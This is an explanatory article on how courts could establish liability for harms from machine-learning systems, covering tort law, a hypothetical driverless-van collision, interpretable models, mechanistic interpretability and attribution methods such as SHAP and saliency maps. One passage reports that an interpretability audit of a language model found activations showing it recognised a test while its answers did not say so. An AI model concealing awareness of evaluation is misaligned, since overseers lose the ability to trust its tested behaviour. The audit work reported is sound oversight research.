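# Explainability of Machine Learning and Legal Liability for Automated Decisions

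## What does a court need to know about an automated decision?

In machine learning, explainability is the degree to which people can follow how a system got from its inputs to its output. Legal liability is the obligation to answer for a harm, usually by paying for it. Both are at issue when someone sues because an automated system injured them or wrongly deprived them of a loan or a job. The court must find out what happened and decide who pays, though even the engineers who built the system often cannot tell why it produced its output. How much this matters depends on what the court has to find. Some findings may require an explanation of the model's inner workings, but others can rest on logs, test results, company documents or a presumption, which is a fact that a court takes as proved unless the other side disproves it.

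The case law is still thin. In 2024 the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars whose summaries of the common law carry weight in American courts, announced a project to draft principles on civil liability for physical harm from AI. According to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Mark Geistfeld, one of the two law professors leading the project, said then that there was still too little case law to summarise, and named "black box" decision-making among the hard questions. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the other leader, Ramakrishnan, reports that American courts have since begun to hear a first major batch of suits over general-purpose models. Judges are mostly applying rules that earlier judges developed for drivers, surgeons and makers of bottled drinks.

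### Rules that nobody wrote

A programmer writes out the instructions for a conventional program, whereas developers using machine learning collect data that represent the problem and fit a mathematical model to them (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022, *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*). The model is a function that maps inputs to outputs.

A network that sorts camera images of the road into classes such as car, cyclist and road sign can be written as f(x, θ). Here x is the image, stored as a list of pixel values, and θ is a list of adjustable numbers called weights, often many millions of them. The output is a probability for each class. The weights start out random. The developer feeds in an image that a person has labelled "cyclist", and a formula called the loss measures how wrong the output is. A common choice is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the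 right label, so the loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 2.3 when p is 0.1. The training program then uses calculus to find which way to change each weight to lower the loss, and changes every weight slightly in that direction. After many rounds over many images the average loss is low, and the developer checks the network on images kept out of training.

Nobody writes a rule such as "two wheels and a rider make a cyclist" into the network. Whatever serves as that rule is spread across the weights, so a lawyer looking for a faulty line of code will not find one. The network has also learned statistical associations, which may or may not reflect what makes a cyclist a cyclist. Where training images were sparse, such as at dusk, its outputs can be wrong in ways that nobody predicted, and Fernández Llorca and colleagues add that an almost imperceptible change in the input can then flip the result.

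A 2016 paper by the sociologist Jenna Burrell separates three reasons why people call such a model opaque. The owner may keep the model's workings secret, the reader may lack the expertise to follow what the owner has disclosed, or the model may be too complex for even its makers to follow. Courts have long handled secrecy through discovery, the pre-trial stage at which one side can make the other hand over evidence, and missing expertise through expert witnesses. Both tools worked in an Australian case that Route Fifty's *When self-driving cars crash, who's responsible?* (2022) recounts. The Federal Court set disclosure rules that protected the intellectual property of the hotel-booking company Trivago. The regulator's expert did not have full access to the ranking algorithm, but produced compelling evidence that its behaviour did not match Trivago's advertised promise of the best price.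 The court penalised Trivago A$44.7 million for misleading customers about room rates.

Neither tool removes complexity. An expert with the source code, the weights and all the training data may still be unable to explain how they produced a particular decision.

"Explaining the model" can also mean explaining either the model as a whole or a single output. Explaining the whole model means showing how this network distinguishes a cyclist from a road sign and in what light it makes mistakes. Explaining a single output means showing why it classified this shape, on this evening, as a road sign. Either explanation can be available without the other. A manufacturer may know from tests how often its network misses cyclists at dusk, but not why it missed a particular one. In *A Vision on What Explanations of Autonomous Systems are of Interest to Lawyers*, Buiten, Dennis and Schwammberger expect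 courts to have a use for both an account of how the system reached a particular output and the conditions in which it is likely to fail. Repeated testing can often identify those conditions without examining the network's internal workings.

### What the injured person has to prove

Claims over accidental injury fall under tort law, the body of rules on compensation for wrongful harm. The person suing, the claimant, ordinarily has the burden of proof, which in a common-law civil case means showing that the claim is more likely true than not. If nobody can find out what happened, the claimant loses, so an opaque system creates a legal problem as well as an engineering one.

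The most general claim is negligence. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists four elements: the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care; the defendant breached it by taking less care than the law requires; the claimant suffered damage of a kind the law recognises; and the breach caused that damage. Causation has two tests. First, the harm must be one that would not have happened without the breach (but-for causation). Second, the link between them must be direct enough, which typically means that defendants are liable only for injuries they could reasonably anticipate (foreseeability).

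Breach concerns what people did, which matters a great deal when the machine is opaque. The modern law of negligence goes back to *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), in which a woman said she had found a decomposing snail in her ginger beer. Route Fifty compares AI developers to the bottler, who must run a safe bottling process but need not predict or control snails. By the same reasoning, a developer who cannot foresee everything a network will do can still be careless in testing, auditing and monitoring it.

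Products liability is the other main route. The claimant need not show carelessness, but must show that the product was defective when the defendant sold it and that the defect caused the injury. The American Law Institute's 1998 *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts: Products Liability* sorts defects into three categories. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a cracked brake disc. A design defect is a fault in the design that makes every unit unreasonably dangerous, and the claimant usually has to point to a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk. A warning defect is a failure to give adequate instructions or warnings. European law uses a broader test, the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect. An injury alone does not prove a defect under either system, because products that work exactly as they should can still hurt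 people, as Open Casebook, a free online law text, points out.

Learned models don't fit neatly into the categories of design defect and manufacturing defect. A network that mistakes cyclists for signs seems to have a design defect, because every vehicle with the same weights has the same fault, but also a manufacturing defect, because the fault departs from the intended design. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues for treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. That would help claimants, who would no longer need to produce a better design, but it stretches a category meant for occasional faulty units.

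Under full strict liability, a defendant is liable regardless of how much care it took. American courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, which the Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) describes as unusual activities that carry a high risk of harm even when people take reasonable care. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) points out that the defendant's reasons for acting as it did are then irrelevant to liability. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), courts developed strict products liability in the mid-twentieth century because injured people had such difficulty proving a manufacturer's negligence, but tort law has not moved to liability without any fault in most contexts. Technical questions can still arise under strict liability. Fernández Llorca and colleagues expect that an operator who has to pay will pursue the suppliers, which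 would require proof of fault or defect.

Several parties can also share the fault. In most American states, a jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault and reduces the award by the claimant's share. A few states still award nothing to a claimant who was even slightly careless.

### A van, a cyclist and a road sign

In a hypothetical case, a driverless delivery van is travelling at 50 km/h at dusk. An automated driving system does all the driving in three stages: perception labels the objects around the van, prediction estimates where they will go, and planning chooses the van's path and speed. A cyclist without lights crosses from the right, and perception labels her "road sign". Prediction treats signs as fixed, so planning maintains the van's speed. One second before impact, the label changes to "cyclist" and the system commands full braking. The van hits the cyclist at 37 km/h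 and breaks her leg.

Suppose the brakes take half a second to engage and then slow the van by 7 metres per second every second. The van covers 13 metres in the last second before the collision, but it needs almost 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h, about 7 before the brakes engage and 14 after. A court can work out from these figures, without looking inside the network, that a correct label a little over half a second sooner would have prevented the collision.

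Suppose records also show that, six months earlier, the maker's own tests found that the network mislabelled one cyclist in 40 at dusk, against one in 2,000 by day. The maker released the system for use at all hours and did not tell the delivery company about the higher error rate at dusk. The delivery company had put off installing an update that improved detection in low light.

| Legal element | Question about the van | Evidence that would answer it |
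|---|---|---|
| Duty | Did the maker and the delivery company owe care to other road users? | Legal authority; hardly any technical evidence |
| Breach | Did they take reasonable care in testing, releasing and updating the system? | Test reports, release approvals, update records, expert evidence on industry practice |
| But-for cause | Would the collision have happened if they had taken that care? | Logs, sensor recordings, simulation, tests of a corrected system |
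| Foreseeability | Could they have anticipated a collision of this kind? | Earlier tests, incident reports, published research |
| Damage | What did the cyclist lose? | Medical records, wage records, repair bills |
| Manufacturing defect | Did this van depart from its specification? | Inspection of the camera, comparison of the installed software with the approved version |
| Design defect | Would a reasonable alternative design have reduced the risk? | Failure rates, side-by-side tests with other sensors or software |
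| Warning defect | Did the maker tell the delivery company about the weakness at dusk? | Manuals, training material, messages between the companies |
| Strict liability | Did the van's operation cause the injury? | Video, logs, medical evidence |
| Shared fault | Did the cyclist's missing lights contribute? | The bicycle, witness evidence, tests with and without lights |

This evidence sits at four levels, and arguments about "explaining the crash" often slide from one to another.

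A court can establish what the system did if the van stored its speed, position, braking and video. Finding out which stage failed is harder because it requires intermediate outputs. Fernández Llorca and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a delivery drone that lands on a child. If the drone kept a list of detected obstacles and the child is missing from it, the expert can offer that as evidence of fault or defect without knowing why the detection failed. If the child is on the list, the expert examines planning and control next. The van's log similarly suggests that perception failed, though the cyclist's lawyer might also blame the prediction stage, which treated a "sign" as stationary while it crossed a road. This analysis requires a modular driving system, whose stages produce outputs that can be recorded. With an end-to-end driving model, a single trained network that turns sensor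 data into driving commands, there may be no list to consult, and the expert may only be able to show a correlation between possible causes and the harm.

The network's complexity makes it hard to explain why it computed "road sign" when it saw a cyclist. Perhaps the contrast was low, or the cyclist's red jacket resembled a stop sign. Sometimes, though, a question that seems to be about the network has a more ordinary answer. In another of Fernández Llorca and colleagues' hypothetical accidents, a street-cleaning robot runs into a baby stroller, and one possible cause is an update that raised the confidence required before the software counted something as an obstacle. In that case, the network detected the stroller, but with too little confidence to meet the new threshold, so the software discarded the detection. A person chose that threshold and probably left a record of the choice.

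Breach and foreseeability depend mostly on what the people at the maker knew, which a court can learn from test reports, complaints and emails. Buiten and colleagues object to letting a producer escape liability by saying "It's Artificial Intelligence, so we don't know", and want producers to explain how they dealt with the unpredictability. The van's maker may honestly be unable to explain the label, but it had the figure of one in 40.

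A court may still need to know how the network works to decide causation. In negligence, the cyclist must prove that she would not have been hurt but for the maker's breach, and a wrong label is not in itself a breach. If she argues that the maker should have trained the network on more images taken at dusk, she has to prove that more images would have corrected this label in time. That can't be determined from the log, and an expert might have to retrain the network and replay the scene. If she argues instead that the maker should have barred the van from driving after sunset, causation is almost trivial to prove, because the van would not have been there. But breach is harder to prove, because she has to persuade a jury that a careful maker would have given up every evening delivery.

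## How far can different kinds of model be understood?

Whether an expert can explain the van's wrong label depends on the kind of model that produced it. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. Models in use today range from ones that fit on an index card, whose calculations a lawyer can redo with a pencil, to networks with billions of weights, and they get gradually harder to understand along that range.

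### From scorecards to language models

A points score is the easiest model to read. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example below, which predicts whether the police will arrest someone within three years of release. The RiskSLIM algorithm selected the factors and points from data.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | +1 |
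| Five or more prior arrests | +1 |
| Prior arrest under a local ordinance | +1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

| Total | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none of them under a local ordinance, gets two points and a predicted risk of 73.1%. The predicted risk is 1/(1 + e^(1−s)), where s is the total number of points, so each extra point multiplies the predicted odds of arrest by about 2.7. A defence lawyer can see which facts counted, and that the same person would have had a predicted risk of 50% at the age of 25. But the scoring is coarse, so two prior arrests count the same as four, and one birthday can change a person's predicted risk by 23 percentage points. The card also doesn't show why an arrest under a local ordinance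 should predict another arrest. The algorithm kept that factor because it improved the fit.

Doctors have developed hundreds of scores like this, according to Rudin, and criminologists have used them since 1928, when Ernest Burgess's parole model gave points for being a "ne'er do well".

A points score is a small linear model. The general form is b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₚxₚ, where each x is a fact about the person and each b is its weight. Traditional credit scorecards take this form. When a model has a hundred facts and decimal weights, a reader can still look up every weight but will struggle to say what any one of them means, especially when the facts overlap, as income and rent do.

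A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction. Emergency departments use hand-drawn trees to sort patients. Rudin's example is a rule list, a tree in which each answer either gives a prediction or leads to the next question. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences, and no arrest for everybody else. The person affected can see which path applied to them. Trees can also handle combinations, such as being both young and male, which a plain linear model cannot. But they grow quickly, and Rudin complains that older tree-building algorithms may use 200 conditions where five would do as well.

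Additive models replace the fixed weights with curves. The score is f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ), and a lender can plot each f. The curve for missed payments might climb steeply over the first three and then flatten. A reader can see how much each fact contributed at any value, though forty curves are a lot to keep in mind. The model also misses the combined effects of facts unless its developer adds terms for pairs of them. Researchers have used additive models on medical and credit data.

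Nobody can follow how a large ensemble of decision trees reaches its result, although anyone can follow each question in the trees. A random forest averages many trees, each grown on a different random sample of the data. A boosted ensemble adds trees one at a time, each fitted to the errors that remain. In a model with 500 trees, each six questions deep, the result for a single loan applicant depends on the answers to 3,000 questions. Lenders and fraud departments use these ensembles widely, and their analysts can at least rank the factors by overall importance.

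A deep network does not even have readable parts. An expert can read the input, the output and its probability, but the numbers in between are not labelled with what they represent. Deep networks process camera images in cars and scans in hospitals, where they can therefore rely on an irrelevant feature without anyone noticing. Rudin recounts how Zech and colleagues found that their X-ray network was using the word "portable" in the images, which identified the machine and was unrelated to the patient's lungs or bones.

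Large language models are deep networks that developers train on text to predict the next word or piece of a word. They can produce a fluent reason for any answer, but that reason is another output of the same network and may not match the calculation behind the answer. Some employers use language models to sift job applications. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes another use, a vision-language model trained with the help of Google's Gemini that assists the company's driverless taxis in rare scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead and the lane beside it is clear, the model's output can prompt the taxi to turn around.

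### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that nobody should make high-stakes decisions with an opaque model and a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces afterwards. An explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model for 90% of people, it misdescribes the model's decisions for the other 10%, and a person reading it cannot tell which group they are in.

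Rudin adds practical complaints about COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. COMPAS takes in more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) contain at least one error. The score also leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, and she suspects that many judges do not know this. With a readable model, they could see the omission and adjust for it.

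Rudin calls the trade-off between readability and accuracy a myth, at least for tabular data, where each column already means something (age, income, number of arrests). In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms she tried differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained more by reading the models, spotting errors in the data and fitting again. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest that asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. One team won a prize for an additive model that could be understood without a separate explanation and was no less accurate than a black box. The three-rule list above had true and false positive rates similar to those of COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida.

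The COMPAS comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because COMPAS did not come out of machine learning and Rudin herself says that people could understand it if its owner published it. The comparison shows that secrecy and 130 factors did not make COMPAS more accurate in Broward County, but how accurate a large ensemble would have been remains unknown. The contest and power grid examples are more direct evidence.

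Rudin also has a theory about why readable models should often exist. A finite dataset usually allows many different models that nearly match the best accuracy, which she calls the Rashomon set. The larger and more varied this set is, the more likely it is to contain a simple model. She suspects that this holds in practice but does not guarantee it for any given dataset. Finding the simple model can take expert time and heavy computation, and a bank with millions of loans may care about half a percentage point of accuracy. Still, for decisions about credit or parole that use tabular data, it seems fair to expect the owner of an opaque model to have at least tried a readable one. Some of the legal proposals discussed later would push owners to do so.

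The argument does not transfer easily to the van's camera. A points score works because each factor, such as "five or more prior arrests", means something by itself, which a single pixel does not. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers, and a cyclist a metre further left appears in a different set of them, so no short list of pixels can define a cyclist. The model has to build its own intermediate factors (edges, wheels, a leaning body), and these are the unnamed numbers that make a deep network opaque. Rudin accepts that sparsity, the use of only a few factors, makes no sense for pixels.

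Her alternative is a network that classifies by comparison. During training, it stores parts of training images as prototypes, such as the head of a particular species of sparrow. Given a new photograph, it scores how closely parts of the bird resemble the stored parts and adds up the scores, so the comparisons are the actual calculation. Rudin reports that these networks are roughly as accurate as the ordinary networks her colleagues built them from. With a network like this in the van, the court could have seen the training image of a road sign that the cyclist supposedly resembled, which would be useful evidence. But a deep network still computes the resemblance, so the expert might not be able to say why a red jacket scored as close to a stop sign. Naming a bird in a photograph is also a much simpler task than driving.

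### What a driving system can record

With a modular design like the van's, an investigator can use the log to find the stage that failed, even if every stage is opaque. An end-to-end model is simpler but does not allow this. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) says that such a model has fewer components and is closer to human driving, in which perception and action happen together, but names the lack of interpretability as a major weakness. This weakness affects engineers before it affects lawyers. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) write in *Driving the Wrong Way* that developers can no longer test one module at a time, and that they fix errors by changing the training data and retraining, guided mainly by best guesses.

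Tesla knowingly gave up a design that was easier to debug. Ashok Elluswamy, its head of AI, said the company had worked on a modular approach "because it was so much easier to debug", but had found it very difficult to write human values into code. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Tesla then replaced its old code with an end-to-end design, and the British company Wayve trains a single network for the whole driving task.

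Waymo takes an approach in between. It trains its model as a whole, with error signals passing back through every component, but the model also outputs objects, their attributes and a map of the road. A separate onboard layer checks each planned path before the car follows it. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) also lists predictions about other road users and written rationales among the model's outputs. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes a similar compromise for future vehicles, with learning across the whole system and readable interfaces between modules.

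| Design | What the operator can log | What nobody can read from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Modular | Sensor data, labelled objects, predicted paths, planned path, commands | Why a learned stage produced its output |
| Trained as a whole, with readable outputs | Much the same, plus the result of any separate check on the path | How far the planned path depended on the readable outputs |
| Pure end-to-end | Sensor data, commands, internal numbers, any side outputs | The steps between the sensor data and the commands |

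The in-between design complicates an investigation because Waymo's components also pass each other embeddings, long lists of learned numbers, and the planned path can depend on these as well as on the list of objects. Even if a cyclist is on the list, the expert can't move straight on to planning, as they could with the delivery drone, because the embeddings may have outweighed her entry. The same caution applies to the side outputs that some end-to-end models produce, such as a map of occupied space. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) regard these as clues to how the model represents a scene that reveal little about its inner workings.

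The industry has not agreed on which design is safer. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said in an August 2026 interview that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale of operation. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), which carried the interview, names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies going further towards end-to-end systems. It also notes that the standards Waymo wants everyone to adopt would favour Waymo, which has a head start.

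### Looking inside the network

If the log doesn't explain enough, an expert can try to interpret the network itself, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. Researchers start from the activations, the numbers that a network calculates between input and output. Each activation comes from a unit called a neuron. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to things that seem unrelated. For example, one neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

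The usual remedy is a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It approximates a list of activations x by the product Dz, where D is a dictionary of patterns and z gives the amount of each pattern. Training makes Dz as close to x as possible while allowing only a few entries of z to be nonzero. One of the dictionaries that Motzkus and Bernhard trained has 256 patterns, or features, with at most 64 active at once. To name a feature, the researchers find the scenes in which it is most active and look for what they have in common, perhaps a car ahead or yellow markings at a left turn.

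A name chosen this way is only a guess based on correlation. To test it, researchers set the feature to zero or increase it, rerun the rest of the network, and check whether the output changes as they would expect from the name.

Gagvani and colleagues did this with their own small driving model, which uses one front camera. Its features fell into four groups, and from these alone the researchers could tell whether the planned route went left, right or straight on in 98.3% of scenes. This is less impressive because the route is one of the model's inputs. When they edited images to change a green traffic light to red and kept everything else the same, a few features shifted sharply and the planned path changed from driving on to stopping. But when they increased individual features that had responded to such edits, braking moved in the expected direction only 61% of the time, where chance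 would give 50%. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.172, so the response accounts for about 3% of the variation in the effect. A court would want much stronger evidence before accepting that a "red light" feature caused a car to brake.

Motzkus and Bernhard, working with two published research models, found something closer to a defect. Features that respond to a car ahead also affected one model's score for obeying traffic lights, presumably because cars in the training data often queue at lights. Such a model might misjudge an empty junction. When they switched off three features that seemed harmful, the model's overall driving score on a benchmark rose to 0.593, from 0.524 for the original. It kept to the road better and had fewer collisions, but made less progress. A claimant's lawyer would see the modified model as a rough version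 of a reasonable alternative design, though it has been tested only on a benchmark. However, inserting the autoencoder by itself lowered the score from 0.524 to 0.496, so the features describe a slightly different model from the one that would have been in the car.

In the other model, no feature changed when the researchers removed the rear camera's images, so the model was not using that camera. This may be the paper's most useful finding for a court, and the researchers reached it without interpreting any features.

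Other researchers trace circuits, the chains of connected parts that carry out one task. The most complete results come from networks built to be traceable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on computer code while forcing most of the weights to zero, up to 999 in every 1,000. The whole circuit for one task, closing quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any quotation mark, another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, and a later component uses both to copy the right kind to the end.

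To check this, the researchers froze every part outside the circuit at its average value, and the model still did the task. It failed when they removed only the circuit. They also worked out how a model counted nested brackets. Because it took an average over all the preceding text, they predicted that long lists would cause errors, and long lists did so even in ordinary models of similar ability. Knowledge of this sort makes a failure foreseeable. But each circuit they interpreted by hand took about a day of a researcher's work, for tasks far simpler than recognising a cyclist, and Gao and colleagues think models of this kind are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

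How much of an ordinary network can people explain? The published figures run from nearly nothing to nearly everything, because they measure different things.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) examined single weights. A language model wrote a short description of when each weight mattered, and the weight counted as interpretable only if the description was still accurate on new text. About 10 to 15% of the non-zero weights passed in the sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. In 2025, the developer of a commercial language model used circuit tracing to study it and found a satisfying explanation for about one prompt in four.

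Research on neurons has produced far higher numbers. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, studied an open language model with 35 billion weights. Using a written description of a neuron, a second model could distinguish passages that strongly activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also removed neurons and substituted activations that the second model had guessed from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. This held only for strong activations, but those seem to matter most to the model's performance, since removing the weakest 92% raised its prediction error by just 2.9%. Their colleague Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that about 90% of the neuron responses in a similar model have one main function and that only 2 to 4% remain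 unexplained. On this view, many of the neurons that seemed tangled had a sensible theme that earlier researchers missed. The cat-and-car neuron, for instance, responded to a V shape that both have.

Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and others doubt it. *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim* (2026) relays the view of Chris Potts of Stanford University that the essay is little more than a hunch. It also gives an estimate by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Both sides could be nearly right, because researchers could know what most neurons respond to without being able to trace how those neurons together produce a particular decision, which is the explanation a court needs.

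Even a correct circuit may not settle causation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, warns that the circuit an expert finds may be one of several that produce the same behaviour. When researchers disable one component, others sometimes take over its function (the hydra effect). The component that produced "road sign" on the evening of the crash might therefore fail the but-for test, because the van would have produced the same label without it. The review describes these problems as open but not fundamental.

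Developers have begun to use such methods on products. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a technique that turns activations into plain text, and Noqta's *Anthropic Translates Claude's Thoughts Into Plain English With Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Anthropic used it to audit its language model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The audit found cases in which the activations indicated that a test was under way but the model's answers did not mention it. Anthropic was checking a general-purpose model for warning signs, not explaining why a particular output hurt somebody. Neither of the driving studies involved a vehicle on the road, and no carmaker, lender or public agency seems to have published such an analysis of a system it uses to drive or to decide about people.

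## Can a single decision be explained reliably?

An expert who has to explain one output will normally use a post-hoc method rather than trace the network's circuits. With most of these methods, the expert changes the input, reruns the model and compares the outputs, without examining the model's internal workings. The explanation's value as evidence depends on its faithfulness, the degree to which it matches what actually produced the output, and even a clear and plausible explanation can be unfaithful.

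### Explaining a refused loan

Suppose a lender's model considers two risk factors and gives these refusal probabilities:

| | Income not low | Low income |
|---|---|---|
| No late payments | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Late payments | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The lender refuses everyone above 0.50. An applicant with both factors gets 0.60, and she wants to know why she was turned down.

One way to explain a decision about an applicant is feature attribution, which estimates how much each input contributed to the output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a popular version called LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). The analyst makes altered copies of the applicant's file and runs each one through the model. The analyst then fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original, and reports the linear model's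 coefficients as the explanation.

Only four files are possible here. If the analyst counts just the applicant's own file and the two that differ from it in one factor, late payments get a weight of 0.40 and low income gets 0.30. If all four files count equally, the weights are 0.30 and 0.20. The first set of weights matches the lender's model exactly near the applicant, but it implies a refusal probability of −0.10 for someone with neither factor. The analyst has to decide how similar a file must be to count, because the lender's model doesn't determine this. With dozens of factors, the analyst can only sample the possible files, which adds to the uncertainty that *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found in LIME's results.

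LIME can still expose a bad model. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes a random forest of 500 trees that classified newsgroup posts as Christian or atheist with 92.4% accuracy. When analysts removed words one at a time and watched how the probabilities changed, they found that the forest was relying on quirks of the dataset, such as words from the message headers, that would not help classify other texts.

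Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The share of factor i is its Shapley value:

φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

N is the set of all n factors, S is any group of factors that excludes i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the factors in S are present. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders of the factors in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second bracket is the change in output when i is added to S. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in output from adding i, taken over every order in which the factors could be added.

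Two factors can be added in two orders. Late payments raise the applicant's probability from 0.10 to 0.30 if they come first and from 0.20 to 0.60 if they come second. Their share is the average of those two increases, 0.20 and 0.40, which is 0.30. Low income adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes second, so its share is 0.20. The two shares add up to 0.50, the whole gap between 0.10 and 0.60.

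According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), only Shapley values have all four of these properties: the shares add up to the gap, interchangeable factors get equal shares, a factor with no effect gets nothing, and a factor's share in a sum of two models is the sum of its shares in each. This uniqueness makes SHAP attractive to an expert witness, but the shares do not measure causation. Without the late payments, the applicant's probability would have been 0.20, and with a higher income it would have been 0.30. Either change would have got her the loan, so both factors are but-for causes of the refusal, although their shares differ.

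The shares also stay the same when the lender moves its threshold, even though the but-for causes change. If the lender refused everyone above 0.25, a higher income would not have got the applicant the loan, and only the late payments would be a but-for cause. At a threshold of 0.15, she would still have been refused if either factor alone were removed, so neither would be a but-for cause. A court that read 0.30 and 0.20 as "60% caused by late payments" would be wrong at every threshold.

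Real credit files raise a further problem, because a factor such as income cannot simply be removed. SHAP usually fills in the missing factors with other people's values and averages the outputs. In a linear model, a factor's share of the score is then βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Suppose a scorecard adds 5 points per late payment and the applicant has three. Her late payments account for 10 points if she is compared with a population that averages one, but for none if she is compared with refused applicants who average three.

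*Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) gives a variant of SHAP that averages only over people who match the applicant on the factors already present. The choice of version can matter in a discrimination case. If a model uses income but ignores postcode, the usual version gives postcode a share of zero, but the variant can give it a positive share because postcode helps to predict income. An expert who reports "the SHAP value" without naming the version and the comparison group leaves out facts that could change the answer.

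Calculating exact shares also takes a lot of computation, because twenty factors form more than a million groups and each needs its own v(S). *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) explains that the common shortcut, Kernel SHAP, assumes the factors are independent and the model is linear. Income and rent are related in almost any credit file, which violates the first assumption.

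For images, experts more often use a saliency map. Using the same calculus as in training, a program calculates how much the score for "road sign" would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. It does this for every pixel and displays the results as a heat map over the picture. If the map of the van's last camera frames were brightest over the cyclist's red jacket, her lawyer could investigate whether the jacket contributed to the "road sign" score. But the map would not show whether the jacket's colour, outline or some other feature mattered.

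A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the decision. A program searches for the inputs closest to the applicant's that the model would accept. Here it finds two, the same file without late payments and the same file with a higher income. Anyone with access to the model can check these results by running it on the changed files. Of these methods, this one comes closest to the but-for question, which computer scientists have also turned into formal tests.

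The lender still has some freedom in what it tells the applicant. To decide which counterfactual is "closest", it chooses how to weigh a late payment against a thousand pounds of income. A counterfactual also describes the model rather than the applicant's life. If she had earned more, she might also have paid on time.

### Do the explanations match the model?

Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, either all at once or layer by layer, and drew the map again. Randomising the weights erases what the network learned, so the map should change. With some methods, notably guided backpropagation, which modifies the gradients on their way back through the network, the map hardly changed. It mostly traced the edges of objects in the picture,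 which looks convincing whatever the network is doing.

Some methods did better in later tests. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that don't modify the gradients do respond to randomisation. For one of them, randomising just the last layer reduced the correlation between the original and new maps to nearly zero. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the result also depends on the task. The researchers made pictures that each contained a digit and a shape, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation and the plain method both highlighted the object that determined the label and passed this modified test.

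Researchers still use the original check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a network that produces its own maps, which changed a great deal after randomisation. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapted it to object detectors, the kind of network that would have labelled the van's cyclist. An expert who brings a saliency map to court should at least have run the check on the network in question. A pass shows that the map depends on what the network learned, but the map could still be misleading about the particular image at issue.

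There is no reference explanation to compare with, so the usual sign that an explanation may be wrong is that another method disagrees with it. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022), 84% of the data scientists interviewed said they ran into such disagreements in their daily work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training the model so that different explanation methods agree about it more, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. The paper treats explanations only as signals to use alongside other ways of checking a model.

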